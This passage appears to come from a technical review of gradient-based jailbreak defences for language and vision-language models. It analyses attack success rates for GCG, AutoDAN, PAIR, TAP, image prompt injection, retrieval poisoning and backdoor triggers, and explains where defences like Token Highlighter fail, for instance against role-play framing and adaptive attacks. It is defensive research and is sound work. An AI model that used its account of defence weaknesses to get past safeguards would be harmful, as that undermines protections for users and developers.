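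Token Highlighter tested Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, both from 2023 and long since superseded. It counted an attack as successful if Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled the response unsafe. To measure how much the defence harmed ordinary use, it used the win rate on the 805 harmless instructions in AlpacaEval, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. It set $\alpha$ to 0.25 for both models and $\beta$ to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2.

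The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna.

| Attack | No defence | Random tokens shrunk | Highlighted tokens shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Manyshot | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| AIM | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| PAIR | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| TAP | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Mean | 0.730 | 0.550 | 0.142 |
| Win rate on harmless prompts | 0.772 | 0.743 | 0.698 |

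Shrinking the highlighted tokens lowered the mean by 0.588, and shrinking random ones lowered it by 0.180, so about three tenths of the drop can be achieved without attribution. For GCG and Manyshot, random shrinking achieved more than half of the drop. Both rely on optimised suffixes, which seem so brittle that changing almost any part of the prompt can break them. The best evidence for the scores comes from AutoDAN and AIM, where random shrinking did little and targeted shrinking stopped nearly every attack.

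The defence was much weaker against PAIR and TAP, where more than half of the successful prompts still worked. PAIR and TAP write a new scene around each request, so the effect may be spread over more words than the quarter of the prompt that the defence weakens. Readability alone can't explain the result, because AutoDAN and AIM prompts are readable too. With 100 prompts per attack, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, which is too small to explain the gap.

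On LLaMA-2, the choice of which tokens to shrink made almost no difference. Without a defence, 69 of the 600 prompts succeeded (a mean success rate of 0.115), compared with 18 (0.030) when random tokens were shrunk and 11 (0.018) with Token Highlighter. Fifty of the 69 were GCG prompts, and only three of those still succeeded with random shrinking and one with Token Highlighter. The model already resisted the other attacks, so this half of the experiment mainly shows again that suffixes are brittle.

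### How much the choice of tokens adds

Shrinking the highlighted tokens also affects harmless prompts more than shrinking random ones, lowering Vicuna's win rate by 7.4 points compared with 2.9. Some of the difference in attack success may therefore come from disturbing the prompt more, rather than from choosing tokens better. A fairer comparison would hold the win rate fixed, and Hu and colleagues' sweep over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on Vicuna allows a rough version. Each cell of the table gives the mean attack success rate, then the win rate.

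| Share highlighted | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 0.142 / 0.698 | 0.463 / 0.751 | 0.597 / 0.772 |
| $\alpha = 0.50$ | 0.080 / 0.588 | 0.335 / 0.733 | 0.545 / 0.757 |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 0.097 / 0.464 | 0.210 / 0.691 | 0.507 / 0.756 |

The random control had a win rate of 0.743 and an attack success rate of 0.550. The two settings in the table with the closest win rates, 0.751 and 0.733, had attack success rates of 0.463 and 0.335. For a similar loss of quality on harmless answers, choosing tokens by gradient instead of at random seems to lower attack success by roughly 10 to 20 points, not the 41 points in the headline comparison. The win rates are only loosely matched, because a win rate measured on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

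The bottom row supports the same conclusion. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the method shrinks three quarters of all tokens, which leaves little selection to do. Yet the attack success rate was 0.210 and the win rate 0.691, not far from the 0.142 and 0.698 of the main setting. The gradient scores probably add something on Vicuna, but weakening the prompt more evenly would have achieved much of the result.

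The results are very sensitive to $\beta$. With a quarter of the tokens highlighted, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.4 more than tripled the mean attack success rate and raised AIM's from 0.05 to 0.85, the same as with no defence. At $\beta = 0.5$, answers to harmless prompts were as good as without the defence, but attacks succeeded almost 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each model to balance the two measures and don't mention using a separate set of prompts to do so. The headline figure may therefore be better than a developer would get against attacks not used in the tuning.

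Llama Guard's labels don't separate refusals from confused answers, and AlpacaEval's win rate doesn't isolate over-refusal. A test on XSTest's safe prompts would show whether weakening words like "Python process" makes the model respond mainly to "kill".

### Other defences, other phrases and adaptive attacks

Among the defences that Hu and colleagues compared on Vicuna, only Semantic Smoothing had a lower mean attack success rate than Token Highlighter, at 0.132. It combines the model's responses to many summarised versions of the prompt, and its win rate was just 0.301. SmoothLLM, which changes random characters instead of summarising, had a mean attack success rate of 0.352 and a win rate of 0.481. Both used 50 altered copies of each prompt, so Token Highlighter needed far less computation. It also did less damage to ordinary answers.

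The comparison with Gradient Cuff, an earlier detector by the same researchers, contains an unexplained discrepancy. The text gives Gradient Cuff's mean success rate on Vicuna as 0.243, but the full table in the extended version gives 0.408, which matches the average of the table's six separate rates. The text's claim that Token Highlighter achieved a 20.7% larger reduction is based on 0.243. With 0.408, the margin would be about 83%. Hu and colleagues repeat 0.243 in the version published at AAAI, an AI conference, which plots the results but omits the table. The table's figure seems safer because readers can check it against the six rates.

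Hu and colleagues also combined the method with Self Reminder, a system prompt with an instruction to answer responsibly. Self Reminder alone had a mean attack success rate of 0.427 and a win rate of 0.684. Adding soft removal with $\beta = 0.3$ lowered these to 0.023 and 0.536. A milder $\beta$ of 0.4 lowered the mean attack success rate to 0.248, but PAIR's success rate rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and TAP's from 0.18 to 0.27. Increases of this size could be chance, but they could also be real, since weakening words that were keeping a model cautious would help an attack.

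Changing the wording of the agreeing sentence made almost no difference. With two other openings, one of them just "Here is", the mean success rate on Vicuna stayed between 0.142 and 0.145, but all three phrases express agreement. If the same tokens also scored highest for a refusal phrase or a sentence about the weather, the score would be measuring general influence on the output rather than anything specific to compliance. Hu and colleagues don't report testing phrases of either kind.

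The Token Highlighter paper tests adaptive attacks by running two search procedures, GCG and TAP, directly against the protected models. The adaptive version of GCG raised the success rate by about 0.10 on Vicuna and 0.02 on LLaMA-2, and the adaptive version of TAP raised it by 0.04 and 0.01. These small increases count in the method's favour, but both attacks are existing searches that were not designed for this defence. An attacker who built a search around the selection step might do better, so the results are a lower limit on the damage an informed attacker could do.

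### Attention slipping and newer models

The same three researchers later proposed an explanation for why soft removal works. In *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025), they measured how much attention a model pays to the plain harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt. For each attention head, let $A_i$ be the weight that the last prompt token gives to token $i$. Their attention rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{request}} A_i \ \text{with the attack text}}{\sum_{i \in \text{request}} A_i \ \text{without it}} .$$

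A rate of 0.3 means that the request gets 30% of the attention it would get on its own. While GCG optimised a 60-token suffix against Gemma-2-9B, the median rate across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The suffix stayed the same length, so prompt length can't explain the fall. The same pattern appeared in three other models. Replacing more of the text in readable attacks with the letter "x" made fewer attacks succeed and returned more attention to the request.

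Soft removal had a similar effect. Smaller values of $\beta$ went with lower attack success and higher attention to the request. This doesn't show that the returning attention restores refusal. Any change that disables the attack text would probably also return attention to the request, so the attention and the refusal could both result from that change.

Hu and colleagues also proposed Attention Sharpening, a defence that uses no gradients. It divides the raw attention scores by a temperature below 1, which concentrates each head on fewer prompt tokens. They compared it with Token Highlighter on four models from 2023 and 2024, using prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and a many-shot attack. For Token Highlighter, they used $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$ throughout. They kept only prompts that had already succeeded, so the attack success rate with no defence was 1.00 for every model.

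| Model | Attack success, Token Highlighter | Attack success, Attention Sharpening | Win rate, no defence | Win rate, Token Highlighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.47 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.51 | 83.2% | 82.9% |

The win rates hardly changed, a better result than on Vicuna. The drops in attack success are harder to interpret because refusal varies between samples, so some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try with no defence. The comparison has no second undefended run and no random-token control, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from the gradient scores. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ left most attacks working on Mistral and Qwen, as it had on Vicuna.

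Hu and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ and kept the one whose attack success came closest to that of Attention Sharpening, so that they could compare win rates fairly. They did not choose it to show Token Highlighter at its best, and a smaller $\beta$ might have stopped more attacks while lowering the win rate. Even so, a method that computes no token scores performed about as well on average, with a mean win rate of 80.7%. This again suggests that attribution is only one of several ways to disrupt an attack.

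Their explanation of why sharpening works also affects how to interpret all these success rates. Sharpened attention may concentrate on the harmful request, so that the model detects it and refuses, or on the attack text, so that the model no longer responds to the request and writes something harmless. Both outcomes count as a successful defence, but only the first results from the model's safety training.

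Independent tests are rare. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Dagger Behind Smile* that Token Highlighter cut the success rate of a fluent jailbreak from 95.4% to 46.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 68.3% to 62.5% on Llama-3.3-70B. They introduced the attack in the same paper, so they had an interest in showing that it survives defences. They also don't state $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and because the defence depends so much on $\beta$, a different setting might have produced quite different numbers. Still, the results fit Token Highlighter's weaker performance on PAIR and TAP, and they suggest that findings from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may not carry over to larger ones.

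### What the highlights mean

Hu and colleagues present the highlighted tokens as both an explanation and a target for the defence. In three GCG prompts, every highlighted token fell inside the suffix. This is unlikely to be luck, since with a request of 12 tokens and a suffix of 20, eight tokens picked at random would all land in the suffix only about 1% of the time. In three TAP prompts, the highlights marked a role for the model to play, a fictional task such as writing a dialogue, and an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure". The last is expected, since telling a model to begin with "Sure" obviously affects the probability of a sentence that starts with that word.

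In prompts that contain no attack, both harmless questions and plain harmful requests, the method highlighted tokens such as "How", "What", "Please", "?" and the full stop. Two features of the method make results like these unavoidable. It always highlights a fixed share of the prompt, so a 20-token question about the history of Walt Disney gets five highlighted tokens whatever their scores. The score is also unsigned, so some of the five may make compliance less likely, as the question mark does in the worked example. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* calls the method sensitivity analysis, which describes the score more accurately than saying it identifies tokens that favour compliance.

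Hu and colleagues reply that they intend the highlights for use after the protected model has refused, to show users and developers which tokens were crucial to the refusal. This only partly answers the objection, because plain harmful requests are among the prompts where the method highlights punctuation, and a model refuses most of these requests without any defence. A developer who looked only at refused prompts would still see highlights that explain nothing.

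Running the model on both the original prompt and the version with shrunken embeddings would make the reply more convincing. If the model complies with the original and refuses the altered version, the highlighted tokens as a group made the difference. If it refuses both, there is no compliance for the highlights to explain. Even in the first case, the comparison doesn't show which individual tokens mattered, and the random control on Vicuna shows that shrinking an arbitrary group can sometimes have the same effect.

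### The ICX360 toolkit

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python package from IBM Research that includes the scoring half of Token Highlighter, coded by two of the method's designers. The package also includes two methods that need no access to the model's weights, because they change the prompt and observe the response. The Token Highlighter code can score any response text the user supplies, including a refusal the model has just written. For explaining that refusal, its own text would be more suitable than a stock sentence of agreement. The code can also pool token scores into scores for words, phrases or sentences. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the influence score outside jailbreaks, to retrieved documents.

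IBM's demonstration notebook, *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, uses Qwen2.5-7B to score a GCG prompt that Hu and colleagues used in the original paper to illustrate their results on Vicuna. The five highest-scoring words all come from the suffix, led by a run of code-like fragments at 10.2 and "Sure" at 7.1. "Others" and "Provide", from the plain request, score 4.7 and 4.6, higher than several words in the suffix. "Physical" and "harm" have the lowest scores of all 23 entries. The notebook doesn't score the request alone, so it can't show whether the suffix lowered the scores of these harmful words. It also doesn't show whether Qwen complies with the prompt.

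The choice of pooling method also affects the scores. The notebook uses one pooling option for words and another for phrases, and "Provide" scores 4.6 in the word list but 1.6 in the phrase list. In the phrase list it ranks second out of four, above one of the two pieces of the suffix. Scores in the two lists are therefore not comparable, and a fragment that stands out at one level may not stand out at the other.

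The sentence-level example is a fluent prompt in which someone training recruits asks how to teach them to injure an attacker. The sentence containing the request scores highest, at 0.32, and the two sentences that set up the role score 0.21 and 0.18. If high scores marked text that favours compliance, the request would be contributing more to compliance than the framing. But the request may instead score highest because it makes agreement much less likely, or because any answer has to depend on the question. The scores are unsigned, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

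The package includes a tool that could test the highlights. It changes parts of the prompt in order of their scores and plots the effect on the output, so a faithful ranking should produce large changes early. Wei and colleagues don't report such a curve for Token Highlighter, and the notebook ends after displaying the scores.

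## Other gradient-based detectors and token masks

Like Token Highlighter, several defences use gradients to score individual tokens, in images, retrieved documents or the input to text classifiers. Other detectors reduce gradients to a single label for the whole prompt, such as "jailbreak" or "harmless". These detectors may be good filters, but the label doesn't show which words led to it, so their accuracy is not evidence that token scores are right.

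### Masking image tokens

In a vision-language model, an encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. In a visual prompt injection, an attacker alters the image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model produces text the attacker chose. Jailbreaking is one use of this technique.

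Zhang, Ma and colleagues (*Localize and Neutralize*, ICML 2026) first tested whether these attacks depend on the whole image. They slid a window along the image tokens, set the tokens inside it to zero and measured whether the attack still worked. It still worked at most window positions but largely failed at a few narrow stretches. This test uses no gradients, so it is good independent evidence that the attack depends on a few specific tokens. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, looks for those tokens with a single backward pass instead of trying every window.

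The natural target would be the log-probability of the attacker's whole text, but a defender doesn't know that text. An easy substitute is the probability of the first token that the model generates. This fails when the attack leaves the first token unchanged. Suppose the model would begin its normal answer with "I", and the attacker's text also begins with "I". The probability of "I" is high with or without the attack, so its gradient mostly reflects whatever makes "I" a natural opening. The image tokens that control the rest of the response may hardly affect it. If $t_1$ is the shared first token and $\epsilon$ bounds how far the attack moves the image embeddings, the paper proves that

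$$\nabla_{e_j} \log p(t_1 \mid \text{attacked image}) = \nabla_{e_j} \log p(t_1 \mid \text{clean image}) + O(\epsilon) .$$

Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that the attack's contribution is negligible. That doesn't quite follow, because their proof also assumes that the model is almost certain of the first token. The probability is then saturated and the clean gradient is close to zero, so the $\epsilon$ term may not be small relative to it. The practical concern remains, because some jailbreaks deliberately steer the opening of the response.

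Gradient Token Masking replaces the probability with the hidden state $h_1$, the last-layer vector from which the model computes its first token. The score of image token $j$ is the hidden-state gradient norm,

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \big\rVert_2 .$$

The inner norm is the length of $h_1$, and the outer norm measures how sensitive that length is to the image token. The hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so an attack can change it a great deal while "I" remains the most likely opening. The defence sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero before the model answers, whether or not the image contains an attack.

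The paper also proves that this score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient of the attacker's full text would. The proof assumes that the direction in $h_1$ that drives the later text is roughly the direction of $h_1$ itself, which is hard to justify. Suppose $h_1 = (3, 0)$, one image token moves the first coordinate by 1 per unit of change, and another moves the second coordinate by 2. The length of $h_1$ responds only to the first coordinate, so the scores are 1 and 0. If the attacker's text depends on the second coordinate, the token that matters gets a score of zero. Also, later tokens in a standard transformer attend to earlier positions' states in the layers below the last layer's output, rather than to that output, so $h_1$ at best approximates the state that shapes the rest of the response.

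The evidence for the score is therefore experimental. The table gives attack success rates on Qwen2-VL-7B for two jailbreaks that control the opening of the response.

| Attack | No defence | Masking by first-token scores | Masking by hidden-state scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | 71.54% | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 97.69% | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The test set has 520 requests, so the hidden-state score stopped about 27 more UltraBreak attacks and 59 more JPS attacks than the first-token score. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the first-token score stopped about 304 of the 372 successful UltraBreak attacks, so it fails less badly than the theorem suggests. The comparison doesn't include masking random tokens. The sliding-window test suggests that masks in most places would do little, but it used a different attack.

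In a controlled test, both scores cut the attack's success rate to 0.91% when the attack changed the first token. When it left the first token unchanged, the rate was 30.91% with first-token scores and 24.55% with the new hidden-state scores. The percentages imply about 110 prompts, so the two scores differ by only seven prompts. More importantly, both scores worked much less well when the first token was unchanged, so the hidden-state score seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

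Masking also reduces performance on harmless tasks. The main text reports virtually no loss of ability on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, but an appendix gives a drop from 62.3 to 56.8. On questions about very small objects in large images, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. The defence reduced the success rates of other attacks on three models from mostly above 80% to nearly always below 7%. A developer facing such attacks might accept a loss of five or six points, but it isn't negligible.

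### Tracing a planted answer through documents

Many question-answering systems retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. An attacker can poison the collection by planting several documents that all support the same wrong answer. TRACE, the method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, uses Token Highlighter's gradient norm to look for that answer before the model responds. It works in two rounds:

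1. For each retrieved document, TRACE scores the tokens by the gradient norm of the log-probability of "Yes, the answer is:". It discards punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and keeps the five highest-scoring tokens that remain. Words or phrases that recur in enough of the documents become candidates.
2. TRACE then makes each candidate the target and scores the documents again, keeping the top three tokens in each. It raises an alarm if the same token recurs in enough documents.

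The decision thresholds are therefore counts of documents, not gradient values. With five retrieved documents, the balanced setting requires four in the first round and three in the second. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, this setting caught 88.1% of poisoned retrievals and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean ones. In 81.0% of the attacks, the flagged tokens included part of the planted answer, which a detector that only gives a verdict can't provide. The test suited the method because the attack planted five documents per question and the system retrieved five, so planted documents could fill the whole set.

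In an ablation, TRACE's false alarms rose from 13.2% to 73.1% when it stopped filtering out punctuation. Token Highlighter's maps of ordinary prompts also highlighted question marks and full stops, which suggests that the gradient norm generally scores punctuation too highly. Changing TRACE's stock phrase to "Answer:" or two similar wordings made almost no difference. None of the paper's ablations replaces the gradient with a count of the words that the documents share. Such a count might find many of the planted answers by itself, because the attack works by repeating them.

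TRACE can also raise false alarms when clean documents agree with each other. The TRACE paper includes a test on 17 questions for which at least three clean documents supported the correct answer. Across three models, the false alarm rate rose to 39.2% (20 of 51 cases), and in 16 of those 20 cases the flagged word matched the correct answer. TRACE can detect an answer that several documents push the model towards, but it can't determine whether that answer is true.

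Its designers recommend it only as a first screen, because poisoning is rare. If one retrieval in a hundred is poisoned, the balanced setting would produce about 15 false alarms for every real detection. They also exclude attacks that plant a single document, which leave no repetition to detect.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as a rare string of letters. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine attention and gradients to find the trigger. They worked with BERT and similar models that classify film reviews and news stories, not with chat models.

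Their gradient score is the norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the token's embedding, divided by the average norm in the sentence. Their attention score is the total attention that the token receives, averaged over all heads and layers, minus the average for the sentence. They multiply the two:

$$\text{score}_i = (a_i - \bar a) \cdot \frac{g_i}{\bar g} .$$

Suppose a token receives 3 units of attention when the average is 1, and its gradient norm is five times the average. Its score is $(3 - 1) \times 5 = 10$. A token with the same gradient norm but only 0.8 units of attention scores −1. A trigger must therefore receive more attention than average to stand out, however large its gradient norm is.

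A sentence's score is its highest token score. If it exceeds a threshold, the defence changes one or two characters in the suspicious word, so that the trigger no longer matches, and runs the classifier again. Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean text, so the defence also alters about 5% of clean sentences. For ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, they had to lower the threshold to the 65th percentile, which about 35% of clean sentences exceed.

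On BERT, the attack success rate fell to zero in all nine combinations of attack and dataset, and accuracy on clean text stayed above 90%. Results on other models were less consistent. One attack still succeeded 20% of the time on ALBERT, and another succeeded 48.5% of the time on DeBERTa, a later model. In an ablation on news stories, the combined score worked better than attention or gradients alone.

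Backdoors are a favourable case for token attribution because one word can determine the output, and the researchers know which word it is. Bastings and colleagues had found the gradient norm very accurate on BERT under similar conditions. When Das and colleagues used short phrases as triggers, the classifier mostly came to depend on one word in each phrase, and the defence still cut attack success to between 1% and 6%. An optimised suffix might behave somewhat like a trigger, but a role-play jailbreak may not contain any word with that much influence. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well the score would work on role-play jailbreaks.

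### Gradients that classify the whole prompt

*Gradient Cuff* (2024) measures how sharply a model's refusal rate changes when its input changes slightly. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a prompt's gradients with those of known harmful requests. *SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on similar gradients. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi) extends GradSafe with a second reply.

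| Method | Target | Gradient with respect to | Rule for flagging a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | Probability that the model doesn't refuse | One shift applied to all token embeddings | Probability below 0.5, or gradient norm above a limit set on harmless prompts |
| GradSafe | Loss on the reply "Sure" | Model weights | Average cosine similarity to harmful examples above 0.25 |
| SafeQuant | Loss on the reply "Sure" | Weights in the last five blocks | Decision of a trained classifier |
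| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | Losses on "Sure" and on "Sorry" | Model weights | Both similarities above their thresholds |

The right half of the table explains why none of the four gives token scores. A weight matrix $W$ processes every token in the sequence. If $x_i$ is its input at position $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ at its output there, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i \delta_i x_i^{\top} .$$

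The sum mixes the contributions of all positions, which can't be separated afterwards. An analyst could keep the terms separate and measure how much each token contributes, but GradSafe, SafeQuant and Gradient-Controlled Decoding don't. Gradient Cuff also loses the per-token information, because it adds the same random vector to every token's embedding and so measures the effect of moving the whole prompt at once.

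**Gradient Cuff** samples $N$ responses and searches them for refusal phrases. If more than half are refusals, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient from $P$ random shifts of the embeddings, with $N$ new responses for each, and rejects the prompt if the gradient norm exceeds a limit. The limit is set using harmless prompts so that the detector rejects no more than, say, 5% of them. The idea is that small shifts make the model refuse a jailbreak prompt again but still answer a harmless one. On Vicuna-7B, the detector lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%.

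Sampling noise in such estimates may account for part of this. If a model refuses a jailbreak prompt three times in ten, noise alone can produce a large gradient estimate, even when shifting the embeddings has no effect. A harmless prompt that the model never refuses would give an estimate of exactly zero. The second step may therefore partly detect prompts that the model refuses inconsistently, which could still be a useful warning sign but would be different from a steep gradient. The method also takes a lot of computation, because ten responses per estimate and ten directions require 110 responses for one prompt.

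In GradSafe, Xie and colleagues pair each of two harmful and two harmless prompts with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss for every weight in Llama-2-7B. They split the gradient matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns. For each one, they average the two harmful gradients and measure each prompt's cosine similarity to that average. They keep the rows and columns where the harmful prompts' average similarity exceeds the harmless prompts' by more than 1, which leaves about 200,000. Because cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the harmless prompts' average similarity must be negative in all of these. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the harmful average across the rows and columns they kept.

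GradSafe needs only four examples to be a useful detector. On XSTest, it flagged 190 of 200 unsafe prompts and about 32 of 250 safe ones. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it found two thirds of the unsafe ones, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain harmful requests, so the XSTest result doesn't show that GradSafe recognises a request hidden inside an attack.

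In **Gradient-Controlled Decoding**, Chiniya and colleagues use 20 reference prompts and compute a second similarity for the reply "Sorry". When both similarities pass their thresholds, the program makes the response begin with a refusal. They report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, but their results show this only on XSTest, where wrongly flagged prompts fell from about 32 to 15 and detected unsafe prompts fell from 190 to 182. On ToxicChat, wrongly flagged prompts rose from about 79 to 129 and detections from 243 to 266.

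Requiring a second condition can't increase the number of flags if everything else stays the same, so given the increase on ToxicChat, the new reference prompts or thresholds must have changed the first condition as well. The improvement on XSTest therefore can't be credited to "Sorry" alone. The third test set, AdvBench, contains no harmless prompts, so its false-positive rate is automatically zero.

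**SafeQuant** (Padakandla et al.) records only the positions of the 200 largest gradients for each neuron, not their sizes. It compresses this pattern and passes it to a support vector machine, a classifier trained on labelled safe and harmful prompts. Padakandla and colleagues argue that a harmful prompt followed by "Sure" conflicts with the model's safety training and so leaves a recognisable pattern.

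The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts found with the share of flags that are correct. The target model was Llama-2-7B for the first two test sets and Llama-3-8B for the others.

| Test set | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff | SafeQuant, random positions | SafeQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.71 | – | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.90 | – | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
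| WordGame | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

SafeQuant has a large lead on the last two sets because its classifier trained on 80% of the prompts in each, while GradSafe had four reference prompts from elsewhere. On WildJailbreak, a version of SafeQuant that kept gradients at random positions did almost as well, which suggests that the labelled training examples matter more there than the choice of gradients. WordGame provides better evidence for that choice, since the selected positions beat random ones by 0.15 even though its attacks replace harmful words with harmless ones, making safe and harmful prompts look alike. A classifier trained on the text of the same prompts would show how much the gradients add, but the paper's baselines don't include one.

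### Comparisons from 2026

Most comparisons of these detectors come from researchers proposing a rival. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested three of the gradient methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against six kinds of attack. Its own method uses no gradients. Instead, a model grades how harmful a prompt is on a numeric scale, and the method reads the probabilities of the digits.

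| Defence | Average attack success | Time per prompt | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.98% | 0.86 s | – |
| Gradient Cuff | 2.53% | 19.26 s | 1.2 GB |
| Token Highlighter | 3.14% | 15.20 s | 65.5 GB |
| SelfGrader | 1.32% | 0.78 s | 0.4 GB |

The undefended model already resisted about 90% of the attacks, so it is hard to tell which defence works best. The defences differ far more in computational overhead. Token Highlighter's overhead is surprisingly high for a method that adds one forward and one backward pass, so it may reflect the implementation. By comparison, Chiniya and colleagues report that their gradient check delays the first token by 13 to 18 milliseconds.

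GradSafe ran out of memory on three of the six attacks. On the other three, success rates were 13%, 1% and 10% with GradSafe, and 13%, 2% and 10% without a defence. Padakandla and colleagues had found a larger effect on Llama-3-8B, where GradSafe roughly halved the success of three automated attacks built on WildJailbreak. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the attacks and prompts differ. The threshold of 0.25 that worked for Llama-2 may also work poorly for a newer model.

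False alarms are another difficulty. In the SafeQuant tests, Llama-3-8B scored 54.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Its score fell to 42.6% with GradSafe and 35.0% with Gradient Cuff, presumably because the detectors blocked harmless questions. SafeQuant left the score unchanged.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rate Gradient Cuff as robust to adaptive attacks, and GradSafe and SafeQuant as not robust. They rate 12 of the 15 published detectors they assess for this as not robust.

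## Checking highlighted tokens by intervention

A gradient score is a prediction of how the model's response would change if a token changed, so an analyst can check it by changing the token and running the model again. Most published checks skip part of this procedure. Every way of editing a prompt also changes more than the token being tested.

### A test for one refusal

Suppose a model refuses a prompt and the map highlights three tokens. A full test has five steps:

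1. Sample several responses to the original prompt and record how many are refusals.
2. Delete, mask or replace the three highlighted tokens.
3. Make the same kind of edit to three random tokens, and repeat this with several random draws.
4. Generate new, complete responses to every edited prompt.
5. Have a judge label each response as a refusal, a harmful answer, a harmless answer or nonsense, without knowing which edit led to it.

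Let $r(x)$ be the refusal rate for prompt $x$. Write $x_{-H}$ for the prompt with its highlighted tokens edited and $x_{-R}$ for a version with random tokens edited. The effect of choosing the highlighted tokens rather than random ones is

$$\operatorname{mean}_R\, r(x_{-R}) - r(x_{-H}) .$$

If the model refuses the original prompt 90% of the time, but refuses 70% of the time when random tokens are edited and 30% when the highlighted tokens are edited, then editing the highlighted tokens lowered refusal by 60 percentage points. Only 40 of those points come from the choice of tokens, because random edits also lowered refusal by 20. For a jailbreak, the comparison uses the rate of harmful answers instead of the refusal rate.

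The random edits need to change the prompt as much as the targeted ones do. Matching the number of tokens isn't always enough. Token Highlighter's random control, for example, did less damage to ordinary answers than its targeted edits did. Deleting "the" is also a smaller change than deleting a verb, so random content words are a fairer control for a highlighted content word. With 100 responses to each of two versions of a prompt and a refusal rate near one half, the difference in refusal rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A test on one prompt can therefore identify a decisive word but will usually miss a word with only a slight influence.

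Many studies edit the prompt and recompute the probability of a fixed response instead of generating a new one. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this on six language models, removing the tokens ranked highest by gradient times input and other scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does something similar with whole sentences, replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens. This takes little compute and avoids sampling noise, but it can overstate a token's effect on refusal because refusals often repeat words from the prompt. Suppose the original response was "I can't help you kill a process". Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the prompt makes that exact sentence much less likely, so the test would show a large effect even if the model still refuses with "I can't help you stop a process".

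Measuring how similar the new response is to the old one has a related weakness. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that methods that match surface words did well on a similarity measure because the wording overlapped. It also includes a reverse deletion test, which keeps only the highlighted text and checks whether the model still produces the same output. This test can mislead for refusals. A model that sees only "kill" and "person" may refuse because the fragment sounds alarming, even if something else made it refuse the full prompt.

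Tests that remove tokens one after another also depend on the exact ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that these tests penalise maps that spread their scores over many words, because a little noise then changes the ranking. Comparing a fixed group of highlighted tokens with random groups reduces this problem.

### What the edit itself changes

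| Edit | Advantage | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | Simple and repeatable | Breaks the grammar, shifts later tokens and may remove the request itself |
| Put a filler token in its place | Keeps the other tokens in position | The filler may be unfamiliar there or have a meaning of its own, such as "end of text" |
| Replace it with a synonym | Keeps the grammar | The synonym may be milder or have its own effect on refusal |
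| Replace it with an antonym | Keeps the grammar | Changes the request, and many nouns have no antonym |
| Shrink its embedding | Allows small changes | Produces an input that no user could type |
| Replace internal activations | Leaves the text unchanged | Brings in information from another prompt |

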